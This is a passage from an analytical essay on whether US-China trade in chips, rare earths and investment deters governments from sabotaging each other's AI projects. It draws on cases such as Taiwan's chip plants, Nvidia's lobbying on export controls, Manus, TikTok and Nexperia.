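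The chips China receives work rather like an equity stake in its rival's success, so Beijing's interest in protecting the supply depends on how it weighs its own gains against American ones. Suppose Chinese companies get 20 per cent of the benefit from Taiwan's advanced chips and American companies get the rest. Beijing prefers the plants to keep running as long as it counts each dollar of American gain as a loss to itself of less than 25 cents. If export controls cut China's share to 5 per cent, that limit falls to about 5 cents.

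This objection is sound about whether the shield protects the plants, but less convincing as a prediction of war. If China invaded, it would lose much of its foreign trade as well as chips, and it might end up at war with the United States, so the shield was only ever a small part of what deterred it. China has also continued to buy less advanced chips from Taiwan.

Stopping the plants would also be a slow way to stop an AI project, because chips already in American data centres would keep working for years and any training run under way would continue. The loss would most hurt a developer that still needed several more generations of hardware. A government that thought its rival was weeks from superintelligence would gain little by attacking Taiwan and more by attacking the rival's data centres. Wright's argument therefore applies best to a long race, in which Beijing expects to fall further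 behind each year.

### Moving production to Arizona

TSMC is building a second production centre in the United States. Hart puts the planned investment in Arizona at $265 billion, for ten chip plants and two packaging plants. In April 2025, when the plan was smaller, TSMC expected the site to eventually provide about 30 per cent of its capacity for its most advanced chips. President Trump has claimed that the United States could win half the world's chip market. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, disagrees and points to plans for 16 plants in Taiwan, according to *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026). Fan (2026) reports in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* that David Feith, a former White House official, also considers Taiwan's role irreplaceable for the foreseeable future and thinks factory permits may slow the move of production to the United States.

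Suppose that Arizona made 30 per cent of the most advanced chips, Taiwan made the rest, and American buyers normally took 80 per cent of the total. If those buyers could get everything Arizona made, a stoppage in Taiwan would cut their supply by a little over 60 per cent, whereas without Arizona they would lose all of it. With the Arizona plants running, China would gain less from stopping the Taiwanese ones, so it would have less reason to sabotage them.

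But the United States would also lose less, which weakens the other part of the shield, its reason to defend Taiwan. Taiwan might become less attractive to sabotage but easier to invade. The years before the Arizona plants open are risky, because a Chinese government that already intended to use force would do more damage to American AI by acting early.

### Chip controls against rare-earth controls

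The United States has blocked sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. The Cairo Review describes the aim as slowing Chinese companies' development of advanced models. That makes the controls a form of sabotage, though they are open and legal under American law.

China responded by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms makers use. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Freymann (2025), in *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold*, reports that within weeks purchasing managers in North America, Europe and East Asia were scrambling for supplies and some manufacturers were considering shorter shifts.

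Freymann links the April controls to American tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles and batteries, while *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) presents them as retaliation for the chip controls. If Freymann is right, the episode is weaker evidence that one chokepoint can deter the use of another.

In October 2025 China announced much wider export controls. They added five rare earths and, for the first time, covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign chips. Exports for making advanced chips, or for AI with possible military uses, would have needed case-by-case approval. That month, a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia also threatened supplies to carmakers.

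The pressure worked at least in part. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *weaponizing interdependence*, China persuaded Washington in 2025 to roll back tariffs and narrow some proposed export restrictions. Rare earths were not the only reason, because China had also closed its market to American goods, expecting farm states to complain.

After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China suspended the October rare-earth controls and the ban on the three metals for a year. It kept the April licences. It also kept a ban on sales to American military users, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms. The suspensions were due to expire in November 2026, when events moved quickly:

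| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 November | China extends the suspension of its October 2025 rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027 |
| 16 November | The United States announces stricter chip rules, in force from 19 November |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 24 November | China extends the suspension of its ban on the three metals to 27 January 2027 |

The American rules also restrict remote access to chips in other countries, but they affected manufacturing immediately. Some Chinese companies had been getting chips from foreign factories without a licence, after an independent packaging or testing company confirmed that the product was exempt. The new rules restricted that route. TSMC halted some orders for chips made with processes of 16 nanometres or below (smaller numbers denote newer, more advanced processes). The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026)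 reports that Chinese designers will mostly have to use much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

Samsung suspended some shipments too. According to 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, the affected customers include TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the AI chip unit of the search company Baidu, though nobody has confirmed how much has stopped. The rules also cover smartphone chips. If those shipments stay blocked, China will lose another reason to want the Taiwanese plants kept safe.

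### Restraint or a pause

The best evidence for restraint is China's decision on 24 November to extend its suspension of the metals ban, a week after it criticised the new American rules. The ban would have returned if China had done nothing. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) interprets the extension as an attempt to avoid escalation. Washington's retreat in 2025 is further evidence, since fear of shortages seems to have stopped some American controls from taking effect.

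But China extended the suspensions for only two months, and Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Beijing may just have been keeping leverage for those talks. The United States tightened its chip rules a week after China extended the rare-earth truce, so the threat of new shortages did not restrain it for long. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen meeting was friendly but left the dispute over AI chips unresolved.

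Both countries have used the time to become less dependent. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. China is developing its own chip industry, though Hart judges that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, is one to two generations behind TSMC.

On balance this looks more like a pause. The rare-earth chokepoint also probably won't last as long as the chip one. Other countries already know how to refine rare earths and mainly need money, permits and a few years, whereas China would have to match ASML's machines, which no other company has managed. If Beijing expects to lose its leverage first, it has a reason to use it before that happens.

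### When dependence becomes a weapon

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why such leverage exists. For efficiency, companies tend to route their business through whichever supplier or service everyone else already uses. Over time this creates hubs that are very hard to avoid. A government with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to exercise it, can then cut its rivals off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. They named Euroclear as one of these hubs three years before the EU froze Russia's reserves there.

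The political scientist Joseph Nye had argued, more optimistically, that "entanglement" makes states less likely to launch cyberattacks, because the damage may spread back to the attacker. Farrell and Newman reply that dependence in these networks is usually lopsided and stays that way. Their detailed cases are financial messaging and the internet, so chips test whether the theory holds beyond them. Nye's view fits the Taiwanese plants well for the period when both countries shared the output, but Farrell and Newman's has fit them better since 2022.

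Farrell and Newman also expected states targeted through chokepoints to try to reduce their dependence. After the United States decided in 2018 to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers, the Chinese government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Controlling a chokepoint gives a state less power in a market with many sellers, such as oil.

A supply tie deters best when both sides would suffer about equally and neither could soon find a substitute. Suppose A can cut off B's AI chips, and B can cut off A's rare earths in return. Losing the rare earths would cost A $20 billion a month for the two years it needs to build refineries, or $480 billion. If A values the delay to B's AI at $300 billion, it won't cut off the chips. But if A has stockpiled enough rare earths for 18 months, the remaining six months would cost it only $120 billion, and cutting off the chips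 becomes worthwhile. Large stockpiles are therefore an ambiguous warning sign, as Russia's sale of Treasury bonds was.

Equal losses are not enough to deter sabotage if striking first brings a decisive gain. If sabotage delayed B long enough for A to reach superintelligence alone, A might accept two years without rare earths, because B's retaliation would come too late to matter.

Threatening to cut off chips also restrains a country only if it would otherwise receive them. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage that a position in a network gives. A seller has that advantage only while it has something left to withhold or offer to restore. A permanent ban therefore ends the advantage, as confiscating assets would, while a suspended ban preserves it, as freezing them would.

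A production hub is more likely to be attacked when one side receives most of its output and the other side can reach it. Taiwan's chip plants increasingly fit that description, since they mainly supply American developers and are less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese coast. China's rare-earth refineries are much safer from the United States, because they are on Chinese territory and American factories still need their output.

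A government that cuts off a rival also loses information about it. Farrell and Newman note that a government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. When Chinese laboratories bought their chips from Nvidia, American officials could estimate Chinese computing power from sales records. As those laboratories switch to Chinese chips, the estimates will become less accurate, and the United States may find it harder to tell whether a rival is far behind or about to win.

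## Nvidia and business lobbying for access to a rival's market

American restrictions on AI chips also cost American companies money. Nvidia had the most to lose, and it spent much of 2025 and 2026 lobbying Washington to let it sell to China. If firms that earn money in a rival country restrain their own government, as Solingen's work on domestic coalitions suggests, Nvidia should be among the best examples, because it is one of the world's most valuable companies and its chief executive could get a meeting with the president.

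### What the theories predict

The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner argues in *Appeasing Bankers* (2007) that financiers in most countries are cautious about war because it brings debt, inflation and unstable currencies. His cases run from the United States before its war with Spain in 1898 to Britain in the Falklands crisis of 1982. The bankers who wanted peace in July 1914 were similarly cautious. But cautious financiers often fail to get their way. American bankers mostly opposed war with Spain, and Congress declared it anyway. In Japan, nationalists murdered a former finance minister and the head of the Mitsui conglomerate in 1932. Caution can also help an aggressor, as when French financiers in the 1930s put protecting the franc ahead of rearming against Germany.

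Brooks (2013), in *Economic Actors' Lobbying Influence on the Prospects for War and Peace*, doubts that business lobbying now has much effect on whether countries go to war. Brooks argues that no economic group in the advanced countries still gains enough from war to lobby for it, partly because companies can invest abroad without conquest. Firms that prefer peace seldom need to lobby for it either, because leaders can already see from markets what a war would cost.

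Applied to AI, Kirshner's theory predicts that banks and investment funds would oppose an attack that might start a war or a financial crisis, but would have little reason to object to a small, hidden attack that leaves markets calm. Brooks's theory predicts that Nvidia would lobby hard over what it may sell but stay out of arguments about conflict with China. The public record fits Brooks better so far, since Nvidia has campaigned openly on export rules and has no known campaign against cyberattacks on Chinese laboratories. But Brooks's reason for the silence does not apply to covert sabotage, because markets cannot react to an attack that investors do not see coming.

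### What Nvidia won and lost

After the first American chip controls in 2022, Nvidia designed weaker chips that it could still legally sell in China. The H20 was the main one by 2025. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia earned $17.1 billion in China, including Hong Kong, or 13 per cent of its revenue. Its permission to sell there then changed repeatedly:

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales |
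| July 2025 | Promises to grant H20 licences |
| August 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue from China |
| December 2025 | Says it will allow the more powerful H200 in return for 25% |
| January 2026 | Sets conditions for the H200, including testing in the United States and a cap on volume |
| November 2026 | Restricts the supply of chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

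Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, argued that the export controls were defeating their own purpose, because Chinese developers who could not buy American chips would write their software for Huawei's, and Huawei would use the income to catch up. He also said that China's market for AI chips could soon be worth $50 billion a year, and that Nvidia needed such income to pay for research. The best evidence against his argument about the controls is a 2024 statement by a customer, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, who said that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Selling chips to China may slow Huawei, but it also gives Chinese laboratories the chips they say they lack.

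Huang met President Trump shortly before both the July and December decisions, so the lobbying probably helped. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeated Nvidia's argument, saying that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. But Lutnick also said that the H20 decision was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, and Huang had attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club in April without preventing that month's restriction. Neither the July nor the December decision allowed sales of Nvidia's newest chips. This evidence suggests that Nvidia could help bring about a decision that the president already had other reasons to make.

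China then kept Nvidia from using much of the access it had won. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. H20 sales that autumn were only about $50 million in a quarter. In February 2026 Nvidia said it had still earned nothing from H200s in China and did not know whether Beijing would let them in. A company needs both governments' consent to trade, so either one can end the income that is supposed to give the company a reason to argue for restraint.

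### How much Nvidia still had at stake

Nvidia has grown so fast that China now matters less to it. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 2026, almost as much as in the whole year to January 2025. If it still sold $17.1 billion a year in China, that would be less than 4 per cent of its revenue at the current rate. It forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that this forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

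The government's share makes those sales less attractive too. Nvidia keeps about $75 of every $100 in sales after production costs. On H200 sales to China, it would keep about $50 of every $100, because $25 would go to the US government. If Nvidia could use the same factory capacity to make chips for American customers, it would earn more. Access to China is therefore worth lobbying for mainly when Nvidia has chips to spare, or if it fears how strong a competitor Huawei will be in ten years.

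The payments give the American government an unusual direct financial interest in a rival's AI industry, but it is too small to make anyone call off a sabotage operation. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s a year, the government would receive $2.5 billion, or about 0.05 per cent of federal revenue. Critics objected that Washington was putting a price on a security restriction, and some lawyers doubted that the government could legally charge for export licences.

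### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in other countries. American law controlled the shipment of a chip to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, but did not clearly stop a Chinese company from using that chip over the internet. The US Commerce Department published a rule on 16 November to close this gap, and it took effect three days later.

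An exporter now needs a licence for chips it knows will go to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, while the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Data centres linked into a single system count as one, and those already over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence now, unless the customer is an American company.

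The rule was only a partial defeat for the industry, because it also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that Nvidia had publicly attacked. Morrison Foerster notes that the government had already stopped enforcing that system in May 2025 amid protests from companies and allied governments.

Officials disagreed about the new rule. The Commerce Department attributed its text to the Treasury and the National Security Council in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, Commerce had resisted the restrictions for some time while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the secretary of state and the trade representative pushed for them.

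Huang resigned four days before the rule appeared, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026). The resignation followed scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, and American authorities are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. The authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore and Malaysia have also made inquiries.

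The dispute between the two departments was older than the resignation, and the House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access, so the rule may not have resulted from a collapse of Nvidia's lobby. The timing does fit that explanation, and the affair made it harder for anyone in Washington to argue for looser controls. Trump suggested that the earlier delay had another cause, and that Lutnick might have put off restricting Megaspeed to avoid a "blow-up" with China. If so, concern for relations with Beijing restrained the government, and Nvidia's lobbying may have mattered less than it seemed.

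### Companies that wanted tighter controls

AI developers have little business to lose in China and can gain if their Chinese competitors have fewer chips. Anthropic stopped selling its models to Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025 and has called for tighter chip controls. In January 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that selling H200s to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic two months earlier, which evidently did not stop him from criticizing the sale of its chips. Amodei has long had fears about powerful AI, and commercial interest need not explain them, but that interest gives Anthropic no reason to support chip sales to China.

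Cloud companies split from Nvidia over the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. Microsoft supported it publicly, and Amazon reportedly did so in private. Both buy enormous quantities of Nvidia chips and would have had priority over Chinese buyers. Nvidia opposed the bill, and Congress left it out of the annual defence act in December 2025.

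Companies that sell to China disagree about which sales to protect. Lam Research, which makes chipmaking machines, earned 42 per cent of its revenue in China in the year to June 2024, a much larger share than Nvidia's. Some of its Chinese customers make chips that compete with Nvidia's. A ban on Lam's exports could therefore help Nvidia, at least until Chinese firms built their own machines.

When an industry is this divided, a government can find a company to support almost any policy. A business lobby for peace between AI rivals would require giving AI developers a stake in China, but they are the companies most likely to want a Chinese laboratory to fail.

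### Lobbying against sabotage

Companies affected by an export rule usually know that it is coming and can send lawyers to argue about it. The Commerce Department, for example, is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. But companies receive no notice of a covert action, which an American president has to report only to the intelligence committees of Congress or, in extraordinary circumstances, to eight congressional leaders.

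A seller may also not want to prevent the attack. Suppose saboteurs destroy $1 billion of Nvidia servers at a Chinese laboratory, and Washington still allows Nvidia to sell there. An investor who owns a tenth of the laboratory could lose up to $100 million, while Nvidia could earn about $500 million by replacing the servers, even after giving the US government 25 per cent of the sale. Nvidia would lose only if the attack led Washington or Beijing to stop the trade. Market access therefore protects less well than ownership against sabotage that stays secret.

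A company that objects to a sabotage operation can expect questions about its loyalty. Officials who propose the operation can say that the company is protecting its profits, and they may be right. If the company has customers or staff in the rival country, officials can also say that it might reveal the plan. Huang's ties came under scrutiny even though Nvidia's public argument was about American advantage. An owner of shares in a Chinese laboratory would be even easier to dismiss, because its money would depend directly on the laboratory's success.

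Companies can do more by refusing to supply the means of sabotage. After Chinese regulators questioned the H20, Nvidia declared in August 2025 that its chips contained no "kill switches", hidden controls for disabling them remotely, and argued against US proposals to require them. A kill switch would let a government stop a rival's training run without hacking into anything. Nvidia had a commercial reason to oppose the idea, since foreign customers would avoid a chip that the US government could turn off. This is the best example of exposure to a rival's market restraining sabotage, and it worked through chip design, which Nvidia controls. Leaving out kill switches would not stop an agency that found its own way to break into the systems. Congress may also overrule Nvidia on related questions, and senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track where AI chips go.

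### Whether China could have such a lobby

Chinese companies lobby their government. Scott Kennedy, in *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005), documented how firms in steel, consumer electronics and software pressed officials over regulations that affected them. China's big internet companies have wanted Nvidia's chips even when the authorities preferred them to buy Chinese ones. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of H200 imports for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which suggests that the companies' needs had some influence on the decision.

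Opposing a policy in public is much riskier. In October 2020 Jack Ma, a founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities halted the stock-market listing of Ma's payments company, Ant Group, which had been due to raise about $37 billion. An executive who questioned a security operation would have even less protection, with no independent court or opposition party to turn to. Executives are more likely to warn officials privately, though outsiders would rarely hear of it.

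China's companies are as divided as America's. Huawei sells AI chips at home and benefits when Nvidia's are unavailable, while ByteDance and Alibaba want the best hardware available. Chinese companies that rent American chips in South-East Asia had a reason to want calm, because Washington could cut them off after an attack. The November rule threatens to remove that access whatever Beijing does. If it does, they will have less to lose if Chinese hackers damage an American laboratory, and less reason to ask their government to hold back.

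## Investment bans and forced sales between the United States and China

The United States has also restricted American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025, and in October 2026 it proposed to ban most new investment. China now reviews what its investors buy and sell abroad. Governments have also forced owners to sell companies, or taken control from them, in peacetime.

### American limits on investing in China

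Outbound investment rules restrict investment by a state's own citizens and firms in a rival's technology. President Biden ordered the first American rules on 9 August 2023, covering chips, quantum computing and AI in China, Hong Kong and Macau. The regulations, which took effect on 2 January 2025, forbid some deals and require investors to report others to the Treasury.

How the rules treat an AI deal depends on what the system is for and how much computation was used to train it. According to an article on Mondaq, the Treasury considered setting the training limit at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. It chose 10²⁵, with a lower limit for models trained mainly on biological data. Americans may not invest in a company developing a model above the limit, or in one developing a system of any size intended for military use or mass surveillance.

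The limit soon looked too high. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), with 37 billion parameters active for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the limit. An American could therefore have invested in DeepSeek, which surprised officials in Washington, and would only have had to report the investment, unless the company's models served a forbidden purpose.

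Congress put the programme on a permanent footing with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, expected the new law to change little. The Treasury's proposal of 22 October 2026 went much further than they had predicted:

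| | In force since January 2025 | Proposed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI developers | Reported or banned, depending on use and training compute | Banned for any AI system |
| Countries | China, with Hong Kong and Macau | Adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| Companies that count as Chinese | Mainly those based in China or at least half Chinese-owned | Also those whose management a Chinese person can direct |
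| Minimum size | No general minimum | More than $50,000 |

Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the Treasury dropped the compute limits because AI is advancing too fast for one number to identify the advanced models. The draft now covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, robots and self-driving cars, so the ban would apply to ordinary software. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft calls all of these "super intelligence systems" because Trump renamed AI by executive order in September.

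The wider definition of a Chinese company is meant to cover businesses that move abroad. Under the draft, a company in Singapore would count as Chinese if a Chinese citizen could direct its management through votes, a contract or any other means. It would also count if its main business activities were in China, wherever its headquarters were.

Many purchases of shares on a stock exchange would remain legal. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the Treasury has been enforcing the existing rules on small deals. In July it fined an American company $200,000 because a subsidiary had invested $92,500 in a Chinese AI and robotics company without reporting it.

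The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) counts about 100 deals reported in the programme's first 21 months and sets a deadline of 7 December 2026 for comments on the new draft. The law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Until then the existing rules apply, and the new ones would not be retroactive, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

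### Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. Its Chinese founders launched it in March 2025. The following month, the Californian venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued the company behind Manus at about $500 million.

The US Treasury began asking whether Benchmark should have reported its investment in Manus. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that it did not have to, partly because Manus ran on other companies' models rather than its own. In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its staff in China. Rhodium Group says the Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move, and thinks the new definition of a Chinese company is probably a response to this. The October draft also covers agent software, so the lawyers' argument about models would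 no longer apply.

Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025 for a reported price of more than $2 billion, and said that no Chinese ownership would remain. That removed the US government's main objection but led the Chinese government to object. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began examining whether the sale broke Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. By March, two of the founders were reportedly unable to leave China. On 27 April China's planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to cancel it, although Meta had already begun to absorb the company.

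Both governments objected to American ownership of the same company. The Treasury worried that American money would help China, while Beijing worried that China would lose the company's engineers and technology. The company's move to a neutral country did not settle either objection. Either government can end such ownership ties, even after the investor has paid, just as either can end Nvidia's chip sales.

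### TikTok's American business

Trump first tried in 2020 to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. American officials feared that China could use the app to collect data on its users or to influence what they saw. China responded that August by requiring a licence to export recommendation algorithms, so that ByteDance could not sell TikTok's most valuable technology without Beijing's approval.

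Courts blocked Trump's attempt, but in April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell the business or lose access to American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. After returning to office, Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while his officials negotiated a sale.

A new joint venture took over TikTok's American business on 22 January 2026. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each own 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the 20 per cent at which the law would treat the venture as foreign-controlled. Other investors, including some of ByteDance's existing shareholders, own the rest. Vice-President JD Vance had valued the business at about $14 billion, which would make ByteDance's share worth about $2.8 billion.

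ByteDance has a larger financial interest in TikTok's American business than its 19.9 per cent stake suggests. It kept the American advertising and online shopping operations. It also licenses the recommendation algorithm to the venture, and a licence fee can preserve a financial tie where the law limits ownership. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that these arrangements could give ByteDance half or more of the profits. If so, ByteDance would lose far more from an attack on the American business than a shareholder of its size normally would.

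The American trading firm Susquehanna owns about 15 per cent of ByteDance, which develops the Doubao AI models as well as TikTok. The influence of Susquehanna's co-founder, Jeff Yass, may have helped to delay the TikTok sale, but did not prevent it. Yass is among the largest Republican donors and funded a group that campaigned against a ban, but Congress passed the law by a large majority. Trump had turned against a ban in March 2024, shortly after meeting Yass, but said they had not discussed TikTok. He also believed that the app had helped him win young voters.

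### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips in Europe, mostly for cars, and packages about 70 per cent of them in the Chinese city of Dongguan. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech has controlled Nexperia since 2019. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on a list of companies that American firms need a licence to export to. In June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to avoid similar restrictions.

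On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 law on essential goods to gain power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The minister cited serious management failures and a risk that Nexperia's technology would leave Europe, and denied acting under American pressure. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator. According to the ruling, Zhang had made Nexperia order up to $200 million of silicon wafers from another company he owned, when Nexperia needed at most $80 million. Wingtech rejected the accusations.

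China banned exports from the Dongguan plant on 4 October, and carmakers in several countries soon warned of shortages. After Trump and Xi met in late October, China began allowing exports for civilian use. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, but Wingtech did not regain control because the court's measures remained in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and left Zhang suspended.

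Wingtech still owned its shares but could not use them to run the company. BP was in a similar position at Rosneft, although the Netherlands and China were not in an armed conflict. The case supports the earlier argument that a stake meant to deter sabotage should carry no votes. If the allegation about the wafers is right, Zhang used control of Nexperia to benefit another business at Nexperia's expense. A passive shareholder could not have done that, so the Dutch government would have had much less reason to intervene.

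### China's limits on outbound capital

China introduced its own general regulation on outbound investment on 1 July 2026. Some news reports linked it to Manus, including Washinmura's *Following Manus Controversy, China Issues New Strict Regulations on Outbound Investment* (2026). The Chinese cabinet approved it on 17 April, according to Yeni Şafak's *Beijing tightens outbound investment rules with security focus* (2026). The approval came three months after China began examining Meta's purchase of Manus and ten days before China prohibited it, so the dispute may have influenced the regulation without being its only cause.

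The regulation lets agencies review any investment abroad that may affect national security but, unlike the American rules, does not list banned AI investments. It also forbids companies to use an investment to move controlled technology or data out of China without approval. Further rules still have to settle the scope and procedure of the reviews (Mayer Brown, 2026). Penalties include fines and forced sales (Pillsbury, 2026).

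The reviews also cover later transfers and sales of foreign assets (Freshfields, 2026). Beijing could therefore stop a Chinese company from selling its shares in an American laboratory. This would do little to deter Beijing itself, because it could allow the sale before approving an attack.

### Whether investment strengthens the rival

The American government objects to investment in China mainly because investors supply more than money. The preamble to the US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, published in 2024, lists standing, help with management, access to talent and customers, and easier access to further finance as further benefits. China's government can also compel private companies to share technology with its armed forces. An investment meant to make the two countries less hostile might therefore help China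 build the AI system that the United States fears.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in 2023 that Americans took part in 401 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, about 17 per cent of all such investments. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, some of it from investors in other countries.

A version of the earlier calculation shows when such help would undo a stake's deterrent effect. Suppose that an American investor's interests match its government's, and that the Chinese project has an even chance of success and would be worth $2,000 billion if it succeeded. With the same costs of sabotage as before, the United States would tolerate up to $200 billion of harm from the project without owning any of it. A 1 per cent stake that it was certain to collect on would raise that limit to $220 billion. But if the investor's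 advice and contacts raised the project's chance of success to 60 per cent, the limit would fall to about $187 billion, and sabotage would be more tempting than if the investor had no stake.

With a 10 per cent stake and the same help, the limit would be about $367 billion. A stake therefore deters sabotage least when it is small and comes with a lot of practical help, as in much of venture capital, and most when it is large and its owner does nothing for the company.

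An American who buys a Chinese company's shares on a stock exchange pays another investor, so the company receives no money, and the buyer usually has no contact with its managers. Heavy buying can still raise the share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise money later. Egan and colleagues explain that the existing American rules also allow investors to buy newly issued shares in a listed company, which does give the company money. But if DeepSeek's shortage of chips rather than funds is typical of Chinese AI companies, money may be the least important thing American investors can offer them.

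The case of Manus suggests that investment can also weaken a rival. With American backing, its founders moved the company out of China and then agreed to sell it to an American company. The Treasury could fairly answer that it had no way to know this in advance, and that another company might have stayed in China. The Treasury's argument is convincing for venture capital in private laboratories, but much less so for passive holdings of listed shares.

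### The stakes that remain lawful

As of late 2026, Americans can still buy shares in listed Chinese AI developers. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is listed in New York and Hong Kong, and the specialised developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. These purchases are exempt from US outbound investment restrictions, mainly on the condition that the buyer gets no more than the usual rights of a minority shareholder. Egan and colleagues explain that a shareholder may have the right to nominate a director if others with similar holdings have it too, but the exemption doesn't cover a shareholder with the right to appoint one. Certain passive stakes in investment funds are also exempt, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program FAQs*.

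A new stake in a private Chinese laboratory may be legal until the final rule takes effect, depending on what the laboratory builds. After that, the proposal would ban almost any new stake worth more than $50,000. Investors could keep the stakes they already have.

Americans may still have to sell listed shares, because the COINS Act requires them to sell their interests in companies that the Treasury puts on a list of Chinese military-industrial firms. The Act also requires the Treasury to consider adding companies from other security lists. One of these is the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's armed forces, which has included Tencent, another large AI developer, since January 2025. The United States could therefore end the exemption for individual companies without banning all purchases of Chinese shares.

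Chinese investors in the United States face review by a government committee, which can examine even a small stake in a critical technology company if it brings a board seat, a say in decisions or access to technical information. The committee generally leaves alone a purely passive holding of up to 10 per cent of the votes. A Chinese fund could probably buy some of Anthropic's listed shares on that basis, if Beijing allowed it. But in February 2025 Trump directed officials to tighten restrictions on Chinese investment in American technology, so a large purchase would risk a political fight even if it was lawful.

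### What the bans do to deterrence

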